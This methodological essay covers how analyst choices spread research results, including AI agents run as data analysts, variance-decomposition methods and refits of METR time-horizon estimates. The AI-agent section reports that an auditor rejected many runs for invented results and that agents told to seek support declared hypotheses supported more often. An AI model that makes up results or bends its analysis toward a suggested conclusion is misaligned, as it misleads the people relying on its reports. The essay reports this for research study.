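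The spread grew when the organisers fixed the design, although they had expected it to shrink in every round. It grew mostly because the teams did not all follow the instructions. To build the treated group, analysts had to turn a verbal definition into filters on the raw data for age on arrival, age in June 2012, year of immigration, citizenship, and schooling or military service. At most a third of the teams matched the definition in every respect. Some included people who had arrived at 16, although the rule required arrival before the 16th birthday. A few selected non-veterans instead of veterans, apparently because they had misread the survey's numerical codes.

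The results therefore split into two clusters. Teams that had built the group exactly as specified were more likely to report the larger effects that became typical in round 3, while most other teams stayed close to the round 1 estimates. The round 1 results had formed only one cluster, when hardly any teams were using the exact group. Forecasters could split in a similar way if they agree on a definition of advanced AI but turn it into different measurable thresholds.

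When analysts received cleaned data in the third round, the interquartile range of their sample sizes fell to practically zero, from about 295,000 in round 1 and 29,000 in round 2. The interquartile range of their estimates was also narrower than in either earlier round. Huntington-Klein and colleagues conclude that data cleaning is a major source of variation, and one that economists rarely teach or review. But the cleaned dataset eliminated both reasonable differences in how to prepare the data and mistakes in applying the definition, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed. Judging by round 2, where the instructions had a right answer, mistakes were common.

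The evidence for convergence is also weaker than the interquartile ranges suggest. The organisers' preregistered tests compared variances, and none found a significant change between rounds. The unweighted standard deviation did not fall. A few extreme estimates can dominate a variance, and in round 3 the estimates still ranged from −81 to +65 points. Typical analysts seem to have moved closer together while the outliers stayed where they were.

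The median estimate rose from about 3 points to 5. When organisers fix a decision, their choice can shift the centre of the results as well as change the spread. Part of the rise may have come from a mistake by the organisers, who left the requirement about schooling or military service out of the round 1 instructions.

Huntington-Klein and colleagues also applied the first method to their own data. Estimation method, survey weights and the treatment of standard errors together explained 16% of the variance in round 1, 7% in round 2 and 2% in round 3. The choice of control variables made little difference to the estimates, even though 64% of the submissions used a set that nobody else had chosen. How a variable entered the model mattered more. Analyses that assumed a linear effect of age gave an average effect of 5.8 points, and those that allowed a separate effect for each year of age gave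 2.4. Reviewers normally examine these decisions, but a study that coded only them would have missed the data cleaning.

Individual researchers were also not consistently high or low across the repeated rounds. The correlation between a researcher's estimates in the first and second rounds was about 0.2, and between the first and third it was 0.02. If beliefs or temperament had pushed researchers towards large or small effects, the same people should have been high or low each time. Peer review had no consistent effect, and neither the researchers' experience nor their background predicted their estimates.

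Each round removed several decisions at once, so the experiment can't show which step of data cleaning mattered. The rounds also came in a fixed order, and cleaning might have made more or less difference if the teams had still been free to choose their design.

### AI agents as analysts

An AI agent in these experiments is a language model that can write and run code, inspect the output and revise its work. Researchers can run hundreds of copies on the same task and change only the underlying model or one paragraph of the instructions. Any difference in results beyond chance must then come from that change, whereas experiments with people can rarely isolate a cause this way.

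Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran nearly 5,000 such analyses, using four models and three datasets: the football data about red cards, data from METR's randomised trial of whether AI assistance speeds up programmers, and a long-running survey of American voters. The instructions fixed the quantity the agents had to estimate. A separate AI auditor read the record of each run and rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented results.

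The researchers also gave each agent one of five personas. Some agents got a neutral persona, some were told that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible, and some were encouraged to look for supporting results. The strongest encouragement was to try many analyses until one worked. The share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most eager persona than with the most sceptical, depending on the dataset. Telling agents that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. The auditor rejected over half of the runs by agents encouraged to look for supporting results, compared with less than a quarter of the others, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. The choice of model also mattered, especially for the football data and the programming trial.

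Miao and colleagues found that belief alone had a stronger effect. They gave each agent a persona, a short paragraph stating a view that real researchers hold, such as that immigration weakens support for the welfare state, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and chose one to report. On the immigration data, agents with pro- and anti-immigration personas reported effects that differed by 0.020 on average. The gap among 42 human teams with a stated position was 0.028, so the agents' gap was 72% as large.

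They then shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes to welfare. The two groups of agents still differed by 0.008, so at least that part of the gap can't reflect different readings of a real pattern.

In the logs, agents with opposite personas got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged over the next nine rounds as they tried different kinds of models, and diverged further when each agent picked its final model. Two agents got the same negative estimate from a simple regression, but one took it as evidence that immigration reduces support, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and added controls. Both responses are defensible. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the final analyses. Human experts reviewed a sample of 40, and 78% of those analyses passed with most of their reviewers. But the experts agreed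 only weakly with each other, so passing this review is not a very demanding standard.

The two studies seem to conflict on whether a belief is enough to change the results. The most likely reason is that they differed in how much searching the agents had to do. Miao and colleagues required every agent to produce 100 models and choose among them, which gives a belief many chances to affect the result. Bertran and colleagues required no such search, and they found large effects only when the instructions encouraged searching. Fixing the quantity to be estimated doesn't explain the difference, because Miao and colleagues found similar gaps when they fixed it too.

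The 72% figure compares the agents with the same human teams whose ideological gap Auspurg and Brüderl dispute. If Auspurg and Brüderl are right, the agents reproduced most of a difference that may have been due to chance. The ideological gap in test statistics, which determine significance, was also about nine times as large among the agents as among the human teams.

### Agents on the finance task

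Two more studies gave agents versions of the finance task that Menkveld and colleagues set for 164 human teams. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) used 150 agents built on two Anthropic models, Sonnet and Opus. The agents tested six hypotheses about market trends using ten years of trading data for a large American index fund.

For some hypotheses, one decision explained nearly all of the disagreement. The agents' estimates of the trend in trading volume had an interquartile range of 10.7 percentage points a year. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares typically found a fall of 4.6%. This decision explained 95% of the variance, and among agents that made the same choice the range was at most a quarter of a point. The agents had in effect defined trading volume differently, and both answers can be right, because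 a fund whose price rises can trade fewer shares for more money. For market efficiency, by contrast, no single decision explained more than 17% of the variance.

Agents running the same model usually made the same decisions. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, the correlation between successive price changes. Every Opus agent used variance ratios, which compare price variation over short and long periods.

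Gao and Xiao then had agents review each other's reports. Afterwards 42% changed a measure, but they were no more likely to move towards the median than away from it, and the spread hardly changed. Next, the agents saw the five highest-rated reports. Among agents that converged on the same measure, the interquartile range fell by 80 to 99%. For market efficiency, 71% of those using autocorrelation switched to the variance ratios used in the top-rated reports. But for volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. There is no obvious analytical reason for switching in both directions at once, and Gao and Xiao attribute the convergence to imitation.

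Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI "Errors"*, stayed closer to the human experiment by using the original trading data and hypotheses and giving OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the same instructions as the human teams. They ran the model 158 times, then used a separate run to read each program and record the option taken at every decision point. Market efficiency had seven decision points and 1,440 possible paths through them. The human teams' paths came from their answers to a questionnaire, so the researchers could compare the two groups decision by decision.

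The agents used far fewer of the paths than the human teams did. To estimate the trend in market efficiency, all of the agents fitted a straight line over time. Only 36% of the human teams did so, and 58% averaged relative changes from one period to the next. About a third of the human teams removed or adjusted outliers, and none of the agents did. A third of the human teams used daily data, but hardly any agents did.

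To rank the decisions, Huang and colleagues multiplied the shift in the median that goes with an option by the difference in how often agents and humans chose it. Averaging relative changes goes with a median 2.83 points lower, and the agents chose it 58 percentage points less often, which gives

−2.83 × −0.58 ≈ 1.6 points

This was the largest contribution of any option to the gap between the two medians. The researchers say the calculation describes an association, because analysts who choose one option often choose others with it.

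The range covering the middle 80% of reported estimates was narrower for the agents than for the humans on five of the six hypotheses. For market efficiency, it was 7.5 points for the agents and 27.3 for the humans. The exception was the share of clients' trades made through market orders, where it was 120 points for the agents and 2.5 for the humans. The agents' interquartile range was smaller than the humans' for three hypotheses, equal for one and larger for two.

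Huang and colleagues use "AI errors" to mean any departure from the human distribution, whether or not it is a mistake. In at least one case, the agents did better than the humans by avoiding a biased method of estimation, which averages daily relative changes and scales the result up to a year. This method accounts for many of the extreme human results on market efficiency.

### What agents can stand in for

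Agents are well suited to finding which of several known decisions change a result, and to testing whether an instruction or a belief affects what an analyst reports. They can also check how much a published description of a method leaves unspecified. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the football experiment, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's estimate.

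The agents' analyses are much less reliable as a measure of how far human experts would disagree. Miao and colleagues use them to calculate how unusual a reported result is (the m-value), but found that only about 80% of the human analyses of immigration used methods that also appeared among the agents'. In both finance studies, no agent averaged relative changes, the method that most human teams had used. Gao and Xiao suspect that their instructions favoured a straight-line trend, but the agents in the other study had the same instructions as the humans and didn't average relative changes either.

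Agents can agree closely even when a question has more than one reasonable answer. When Gao and Xiao repeated the first stage with 35 agents from OpenAI, 34 of them measured trading volume in shares, and the interquartile range was 1.7 points instead of 10.7. Someone who used only those agents would have concluded that analyst choices hardly affect the trend in volume, but measuring volume in dollars reverses the trend's sign.

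## How to divide a spread of results among the decisions behind it

Gao and Xiao traced 95% of the disagreement about trading volume to a single decision. That figure is a variance share, the part of the variance in results associated with one decision, given the options allowed for every decision. Other ways of dividing a disagreement among its sources can rank the same decisions differently. An example small enough to check by hand shows the differences.

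### Eight forecasts from three decisions

Suppose some analysts want to know when AI systems will reach a milestone, and they all extrapolate the time horizon exponentially:

months to the milestone = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / present horizon)

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the analysts disagree about the three inputs. The doubling time could be 4 or 7 months. The horizon that represents the milestone could be 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, or 2,000 hours, about a year. The present horizon could be 5 or 12 hours, depending on the tasks used to measure it.

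To get from 5 hours to 167, the horizon has to grow 33.4-fold, which takes 5.06 doublings. At 4 months each, that is 20.2 months. The other seven combinations work the same way:

| Target horizon | Present horizon | Months, doubling every 4 months | Months, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | 12 hours | 15.2 | 26.6 |
| 167 hours | 5 hours | 20.2 | 35.4 |
| 2,000 hours | 12 hours | 29.5 | 51.7 |
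| 2,000 hours | 5 hours | 34.6 | 60.5 |

### Changing one assumption at a time

The most popular method, according to *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, is to change one input from its baseline value, note how far the result moves, and reset that input before changing the next. For example, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that one parameter of the AI Futures Model, which governs whether time horizons grow superexponentially, could by itself move the date of Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

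The result depends on the baseline. Here are the effects of changing each input in the example, starting from the earliest forecast and then from the latest:

| Input changed | From the earliest forecast (15.2 months) | From the latest forecast (60.5 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | +11.4 | −25.9 |
| Target horizon | +14.3 | −25.1 |
| Present horizon | +5.1 | −8.8 |
| Sum | +30.8 | −59.8 |

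The target matters most when starting from one forecast, and the doubling time matters most when starting from the other. Neither column adds up to the 45.3 months between the two forecasts, because the formula multiplies the doubling time by the number of doublings. Three extra months per doubling add 11.4 months when the milestone is 3.8 doublings away, and 25.9 months when it is 8.6 doublings away. The effect of the doubling time therefore depends on the other two inputs.

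*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) explains that modellers like to change one input at a time because any change in the result must come from that input, and because a model is less likely to crash if most of its inputs stay at familiar values. But with ten decisions of two options each, this method runs only 11 of the 1,024 possible combinations. For ten inputs that vary over a continuous range, Saltelli and colleagues calculate that it leaves more than 99.75% of the space unexplored. They regard the method as perfunctory unless the modeller has shown that the model is linear.

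### Stepwise accounts of a gap

To explain why two models disagree, an analyst can turn one into the other by changing its inputs one at a time and keeping each change. The AI Futures Project explained a five-year gap between two of its own models this way. The effects of the successive changes always add up to the whole gap, which makes this kind of account look more conclusive than a list of the effects each change has on its own.

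However, the size of each part depends on the order of the steps. Lunt, Chandan and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-variate factorisation of numerical simulations*, illustrate this with the Pliocene, a period about three million years ago when the oceans were 2.5 to 3.5 °C warmer than before industrialisation. Climate modellers want to know how much of the warmth came from carbon dioxide and how much from smaller ice sheets. Let T₀₀ be the simulated temperature with pre-industrial values of both, T₁₀ the temperature with Pliocene carbon dioxide only, T₀₁ with Pliocene ice only, and T₁₁ with both. The effect of carbon dioxide is then

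T₁₀ − T₀₀ if carbon dioxide changes first, or T₁₁ − T₀₁ if ice changes first

Both are valid, and they differ whenever the two causes interact. The DACA experiment has the same problem because its rounds ran in a fixed order.

Three inputs allow six orders. These are the contributions, in months, to the gap between the earliest and latest forecasts in the example:

| Order of changes | Doubling time | Target horizon | Present horizon |
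|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time, target, present | 11.4 | 25.1 | 8.8 |
| Doubling time, present, target | 11.4 | 25.1 | 8.8 |
| Target, doubling time, present | 22.1 | 14.3 | 8.8 |
| Target, present, doubling time | 25.9 | 14.3 | 5.1 |
| Present, doubling time, target | 15.2 | 25.1 | 5.1 |
| Present, target, doubling time | 25.9 | 14.3 | 5.1 |
| Average | 18.7 | 19.7 | 6.9 |

Every row adds up to 45.3, apart from rounding, but the doubling time accounts for between a quarter and well over half of the gap, depending on the order in which the choices are changed. An author could make it look unimportant by changing it first.

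One way to keep the order of the steps from affecting the division is to report the interactions separately. With two causes, the interaction is T₁₁ − T₁₀ − T₀₁ + T₀₀. In the forecasting example, starting from the earliest forecast, changing each input alone accounts for 30.8 months in total. The interaction between the doubling time and the target adds 10.7 months, and the interaction between the doubling time and the present horizon adds 3.8. The division still depends on which forecast is the baseline.

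Lunt and colleagues also propose averaging over every possible order, as in the last row of the table. The averages add up to the whole gap, and they are the same whichever model the analyst starts from. This requires running every combination of inputs, whereas a single stepwise account of three inputs needs only four runs.

Even the averages explain only the gap between two particular forecasts, and that gap can be a poor guide to how much the analysts disagree. In the example, one analyst might choose a 4-month doubling time and a 2,000-hour target, while another chooses 7 months and 167 hours. If both put the present horizon at 12 hours, their forecasts are 29.5 and 26.6 months. The forecasts are close because the analysts' differences on the two most important inputs nearly cancel.

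### Sobol indices

When there are many forecasts, an analyst can divide their variance instead of the gap between two of them. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The eight forecasts have a mean of 34.2 months and a variance of 204.3, so the standard deviation is 14.3 months. This calculation weights each option equally and treats the three decisions as independent.

The usual tools are two measures named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, define both. If Y is the result and Xᵢ is one decision, then

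first-order index of Xᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

total index of Xᵢ = 1 − Var(E[Y | all decisions except Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average result when decision Xᵢ is fixed at a given option. The first-order index is the fraction of the variance that would disappear, on average, if everyone learned the right option for that decision only. The total index is the fraction that would remain, on average, if everyone learned the right option for every decision except that one.

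In the example, the average forecast is 24.9 months with a 4-month doubling time and 43.5 months with a 7-month one. Each average is 9.33 months from the overall mean, so the variance of the averages is 9.33², or 87.1. Dividing this by the total variance of 204.3 gives a first-order index of 43%. The averages for the two targets are 24.4 and 44.1 months, so their variance is 9.85², or 97.0, and the index is 47%. The averages for the two values of the present horizon are 30.7 and 37.7 months, so their variance is 3.47², or 12.1, and the index is 6%.

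Together these explain 96% of the variance. The other 4% comes from interactions, mostly between the doubling time and the target. Moving to the higher target adds 14.3 months when the horizon doubles every 4 months and 25.1 when it doubles every 7. With two equally weighted options for each decision, the interaction's variance is the square of a quarter of the difference between those two figures, or 7.2. The interaction between the doubling time and the present horizon adds another 0.9, calculated the same way. The number of doublings is log₂(target / present), which equals log₂ target minus log₂ present, so the effects of the target and the present horizon add up and the two don't interact.

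A decision's total index counts every interaction involving that decision. The total indices are 51% for the target, 47% for the doubling time and 6% for the present horizon. They sum to 104% because each interaction is counted twice.

Interactions can be much larger than this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether a software intelligence explosion could occur, meaning that AI progress keeps accelerating with a fixed supply of chips and human researchers. An explosion occurred in 49% of 200,000 random draws of the model's six uncertain inputs. The first-order index was 0.45 for the rate of efficiency progress (how fast AI systems come to need less computation for the same work), 0.11 for the growth of research inputs, and at most 0.02 for each of the other four.

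Those six figures sum to only 0.61, so the remaining 39% of the variance comes from interactions. Tadepalli also reports that learning all the inputs except efficiency progress would remove 24% of the variance. The total index of efficiency progress is therefore 1 − 0.24, or 0.76, far above its first-order index. This is because an explosion in the model requires both the efficiency of AI systems and the range of research tasks they can do to increase fast enough. If efficiency improves too slowly, the other inputs can't produce an explosion. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced one, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

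### Shapley shares

Neither set of Sobol indices adds up to 100% when decisions interact. Shapley shares do. They come from a 1953 solution by Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician and economist, to the problem of dividing what a team produces among its members. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, treat the decisions as the team and the explained variance as its output. Take the decisions in some order, reveal them one by one, and record how much the explained variance rises when each is revealed. A decision's Shapley share is its average rise over all possible orders:

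Shapley share of Xᵢ = average over all orders of [V(Xᵢ and the decisions before it) − V(the decisions before it)] / Var(Y)

V(a set of decisions) is Var(E[Y | that set]), the same quantity as in the first-order index.

In the example, the doubling time accounts for 87.1 of the total variance of 204.3 when it comes first, 94.3 when it follows only the target, 88.0 when it follows only the present horizon, and 95.2 when it comes last. It comes first in two of the six orders and last in two, so its average over all six is 91.1, or 45% of the total. The last row of the stepwise table was calculated with the same averaging, applied to a gap instead of variance.

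| | First-order index | Shapley share | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target horizon | 47% | 49% | 51% |
| Doubling time | 43% | 45% | 47% |
| Present horizon | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Sum | 96% | 100% | 104% |

When the decisions are independent, as they are here, Owen and Prieur's shortcut is to split each interaction equally among the decisions involved in it. The Shapley share then lies between the first-order and total indices. Plischke (2022) shows that it can't exceed the midpoint of the two, and equals the midpoint when no interaction involves more than two decisions. The example has no larger interactions, so readers can check the middle column by averaging the other two. For efficiency progress in Tadepalli's model, these bounds put the Shapley share between 45% and about 60%.

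The equal split is a convention, since nothing in the model makes half of an interaction belong to each decision. Shapley proved that no other division satisfies four reasonable conditions, among them that the shares add up to the total, that a member who never adds anything gets nothing, and that members who always add the same amount get equal shares. A reader still needs the Sobol indices to know how much of the spread comes from interactions.

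Shapley shares also take a lot of computation. An exact calculation requires the explained variance of every non-empty set of decisions, and d decisions form 2^d − 1 such sets. METR counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model, which would make about 8.6 billion sets. Modellers can instead estimate the shares from a sample of orders, or treat a group of related parameters as one decision.

A decision's share of the variance can differ from its share of the gap between the earliest and latest forecasts, even when both shares are averaged over all orders. The present horizon accounts for 15% of the gap (6.9 of 45.3 months) but only 6% of the variance. Variance squares the distances, which exaggerates the difference between the largest contributors and the rest.

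### The options determine the shares

Suppose the analysts agree that a 2,000-hour target is too demanding and replace it with 500 hours, changing nothing else. The forecasts now run from 15 to 47 months, with a standard deviation of 9.7 months. The second column below shows the new shares, and the third shows the shares if 2,000 hours stays on the list but only one analyst in ten would choose it.

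| | Target of 167 or 2,000 hours, equally likely | Target of 167 or 500 hours, equally likely | Target of 2,000 hours for one analyst in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target horizon | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Doubling time | 43% | 65% | 51% |
| Present horizon | 6% | 13% | 12% |
| Interactions | 4% | 2% | 3% |

Narrowing the options for the target changed every share and gave the doubling time the largest one. The present horizon still contributes 12.1 to the variance, but its share has doubled because the total is smaller. The doubling time's contribution fell from 87.1 to 61.3 because it now multiplies fewer doublings on average, but its share rose because the total fell proportionally more.

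A variance share therefore reflects the options the analyst included as well as the world. "The target explains 47% of the disagreement" can't be interpreted without the list of targets and their weights. If the analyst includes only one option for a decision, that decision gets a share of zero, however much it matters. All eight forecasts assume exponential growth, so the choice between exponential and superexponential growth gets a share of zero here.

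Deciding which input ranges to admit is itself an analyst choice. Saltelli and colleagues warn that modellers may "massage" the uncertainty of their inputs to get a more convenient range of results. Tadepalli writes that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it reflects input ranges chosen to span the published evidence. The 45% for efficiency progress also depends on those ranges. Published estimates differ more on that input than on any other, by a factor of ten, so the method was always likely to rank it highly.

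Hart and Gremaud offer a partial check that reweights existing model runs. Their method searches for the change of weights that would alter the indices most and recalculates the indices without running the model again. The third column of the table is a simple case, since it gives the original eight forecasts different weights. Reweighting can show that a ranking is fragile, but it can't show the effect of an option that nobody ran.

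### Choices that go together

So far we have assumed that analysts choose a doubling time and a target independently, but forecasters' choices are often related. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo reports that switching the time-horizon trend from superexponential to exponential, with the other parameters fixed, delays the Automated Coder milestone by five years, to 2034. But he doubts that the other parameters should stay fixed. Someone who believes in an exponential trend would interpret horizon lengths differently, and might therefore choose a different target for the milestone.

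Choices made as a package can widen or narrow the spread. If the analysts in the example who choose a 4-month doubling time always choose the 167-hour target, and those who choose 7 months always choose 2,000 hours, only four forecasts remain: 15.2, 20.2, 51.7 and 60.5 months. The standard deviation rises from 14.3 months to 19.5. If the pairings are swapped, the forecasts are 26.6, 29.5, 34.6 and 35.4 months, and the standard deviation falls to 3.6. The present horizon, which explained little of the spread before, then has a first-order index of 91%.

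Sobol indices become hard to interpret in such cases. With the first pairing, the doubling time and the target each have a first-order index of 97%, because anyone who knows one also knows the other. Shapley shares are easier to interpret because, as *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) points out, they are never negative and sum to the total variance even when inputs are correlated. Here they are 48% each for the doubling time and the target and 3% for the present horizon.

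But these shares no longer show what would happen if an analyst changed a decision. Owen and Prieur give an example in which the result depends on only one of two correlated inputs. The unused input still receives a share of ρ²/2, where ρ is the correlation between the two, which is 18% when the correlation is 0.6. Similarly, if bullish forecasters happened to favour one programming language, the choice of language could be assigned a share of the disagreement about AI even if it had no effect on the estimates. Finding a decision's own effect still requires rerunning the analysis with only that decision changed, including in combinations that no real analyst would choose.

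### Dates that may never arrive

Variance also requires every result to be a finite number, and some AI forecasts have no date because a trend may level off below the target or a government may stop development. Suppose a ninth analyst in the example answers "never". The variance is then infinite, and nobody can divide it into shares. The organiser could replace "never" with an arbitrary number of years, but the difference between that answer and the other eight would then account for 80% of the variance if the number were ten and 99% if it were fifty.

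Very late dates cause a milder version of the same problem. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a timelines forecast with a 10th percentile in mid 2027, a median in mid 2032 and a 90th percentile in 2085. The 90th percentile is about ten times as far from the median as the 10th percentile is. Because variance depends on squared distances from the mean, decisions that affect only the late tail would account for most of the variance, even if they hardly changed the chance of arrival in the next ten years.

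Medians are much less sensitive to the tail. Adding the "never" answer moves the median in the example from 32 months to 35, whatever code the organiser gives that answer. An analyst can compare decisions by reporting how far the median moves between each decision's options while the other decisions vary. That gives 20 months for the target, 19 for the doubling time and 7 for the present horizon. METR used this approach in its simpler model, which has eight parameters. It plotted the median year in which AI automates 99% of AI research and development against each parameter, while drawing the others at random. The two parameters that delayed the median most were how quickly software improvements become harder to find and how much more capable AI must become to automate a further share of the work. But shifts in the median don't add up to the whole spread, so an analyst can use them to rank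 decisions but not to assign each decision a share of the spread.

Another option is to divide the variance of the logarithm of the waiting time, so that every doubling of the wait counts equally. In Lifland's forecast, measured from the end of 2025, the upper half of the range covers 3.2 doublings and the lower half 2.1, so the range is far less lopsided than it is in years. Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition, which reduces interactions between decisions. In the worked example, interactions fall from 4% of the variance to less than 1%, and they would disappear from a risk estimate that is a product of independent probabilities. Logarithms don't help with answers of "never", because the logarithm of an infinite wait is also infinite.

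The probability of arrival by a fixed date can be used in every case. Each forecast becomes a 1 if the milestone arrives by that date and a 0 if it arrives later or never. If p is the fraction of ones, the variance is p(1 − p), and the Sobol and Shapley formulas apply unchanged. Tadepalli treats whether an explosion occurs in this way. This measure is also often more useful for decisions, since a government planning for the next three years has little use for the difference between 2060 and 2085.

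When the result is whether a forecast falls within a deadline, each decision's share depends on the deadline chosen. Six of the eight original forecasts fall within 36 months, and the two that miss combine the slow doubling time with the high target. The first-order indices are a third for the doubling time, a third for the target and zero for the present horizon, and the remaining third is interaction. With a deadline of 30 months, four forecasts arrive in time and each of the three decisions has an index of 25%, so the six-month change makes the present horizon, which was irrelevant, as important as the other two. Anyone using this measure should fix the deadline before seeing the shares, or report the shares for several deadlines.

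## Refitting the data on AI progress

Any forecast that extrapolates time horizons depends on the choices made in measuring them. METR publishes its test results and analysis code, so other people can change an assumption, rerun the analysis and see how much the horizons change. Alexander Barry did this for METR in a March 2026 note, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. Barry focused on Claude Opus 4.6, the Anthropic model that then had the longest 50% horizon, because modelling assumptions affect the strongest AIs most.

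### From test results to a time horizon

METR's task set has about 230 tasks from about 80 families of similar tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a skilled human about a second, and none takes longer than 30 hours. Each AI attempts each task several times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR then assumes that the AI's chance of success, p, falls with the task's length, t, along an S-shaped logistic curve:

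p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

The two unknowns are h, which sets the curve's position, and β, which sets its steepness. For each AI separately, METR chooses the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to tasks from large families, so that twenty near-copies of a task don't dominate the result.

Rearranging the formula gives p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β. At a success rate of 50% the left side is 1, so t equals h. At 80% the left side is 4. Therefore

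50% time horizon = h

80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon depends on the steepness of the fitted curve (β) as well as its position. It is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1 and a tenth when β is 0.6, which is about right for Opus 4.6. METR estimated the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes.

### Other curves for the same results

The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but AIs occasionally fail them. Those failures strongly affect the fit, because the method penalises an outcome by the logarithm of how improbable it was. The penalty for a failure is 6.9 if the curve gave a 99.9% chance of success, and 0.7 if it gave 50%. A shallower curve avoids the large penalties, but it moves the 50% point towards longer tasks and the 80% point towards shorter ones. The data include no tasks over 30 hours, so little at the long end of the curve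 constrains the fit.

Barry demonstrated the problem by altering the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. This made the AI's record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

Barry then tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the success rates. Some gave the curve a thicker tail or a ceiling of 99.5%, some used a single steepness for all AIs, and some smoothed the data without assuming a formula. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods gave horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. The choice of method mattered less for most other AIs. The alternatives mostly lowered the 50% horizons of recent AIs, by up to 35%.

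To compare these curves, Barry left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and checked how well it predicted the missing results. Using a single steepness for all AIs gave the best predictions, though several other methods, including the original one, did about equally well. With a single steepness, the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 would be about 8 hours 20 minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned another assumption, that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its length. They instead fitted a single flexible curve shared by all 26 AIs. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so 30-minute tasks are only slightly harder for AIs than 2-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes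 to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian's two models scored better than the straight-line version on all twelve measures of how well they predicted left-out tasks. The refit substantially changes the horizons of AIs from the GPT-4 era, moving some outside METR's 95% confidence intervals, but barely changes those of the strongest AIs. A forecaster who starts from the latest horizon can therefore mostly ignore the refit, unless the line turns flat or steep again for tasks longer than those in the set, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume it won't.

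### Private tasks and uncertain task lengths

About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and an analyst could reasonably leave them out because an AI might have seen them in training. Leaving them out changes the 50% horizon by no more than 5 to 10% for most AIs, but it cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry thinks the high scores are legitimate. If so, a few tasks that happen to suit Opus 4.6 add hours to its measured horizon.

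The lengths of the tasks are uncertain too. METR usually pays skilled people to attempt a task and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no such times, a researcher estimates the length. Barry calculated that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates within a factor of 4. Because of these errors, the tasks that appear longest are likely to be ones whose lengths METR has overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest AIs.

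A simple remedy is to count every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task. This lowers the 50% horizons of recent AIs by 10 to 15%. Barry also used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", which adds further noise to the task lengths, measures how the horizon responds and extrapolates backwards to zero noise. If λ is the amount of added noise, as a multiple of what the data already contain, the method fits

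horizon with added noise / observed horizon = e^(bλ)

and estimates the noise-free horizon by setting λ to −1. For Opus 4.6 the result is 7 hours 38 minutes, a fall of 36%. But doubling the noise sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%, so the true correction could plausibly be anything from zero to 60%.

The effects of these changes overlap. Using a single steepness lowers the horizon for Opus 4.6 by about 30%, and the noise correction lowers it by 36%. If the two worked independently, the horizon would fall to about 5 hours 20 minutes. Barry's combined figure is 7 hours 51 minutes, because the noise correction removes only 6% once all AIs share a steepness. An analyst who changed one assumption at a time from METR's baseline and then combined the effects would count much of the same reduction twice.

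The 80% horizon has produced a much larger disagreement. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fits a model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. The 80% horizon can then mean the length at which an AI has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length, or a task picked at random from those of that length. For the newest AI in the data, the first definition gave around 110 minutes and the second gave 5 minutes, while METR's figure was 42 minutes. Moss originally wrote that METR's method used the first definition, but withdrew the claim after METR's staff replied.

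A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model, also using the second definition, and got about twice METR's figures for recent AIs, while Moss got about an eighth of them. The statistician suspected that the results differed because Moss had included tasks without measured human times when estimating how much difficulty varies, which adds the noise in their estimated lengths to the real variation. The comparison is rough because the two analyses used different versions of the task set, but the gap of about sixteenfold between such similar models is far larger than any in Barry's comparison of curves.

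### A correction that was not a choice

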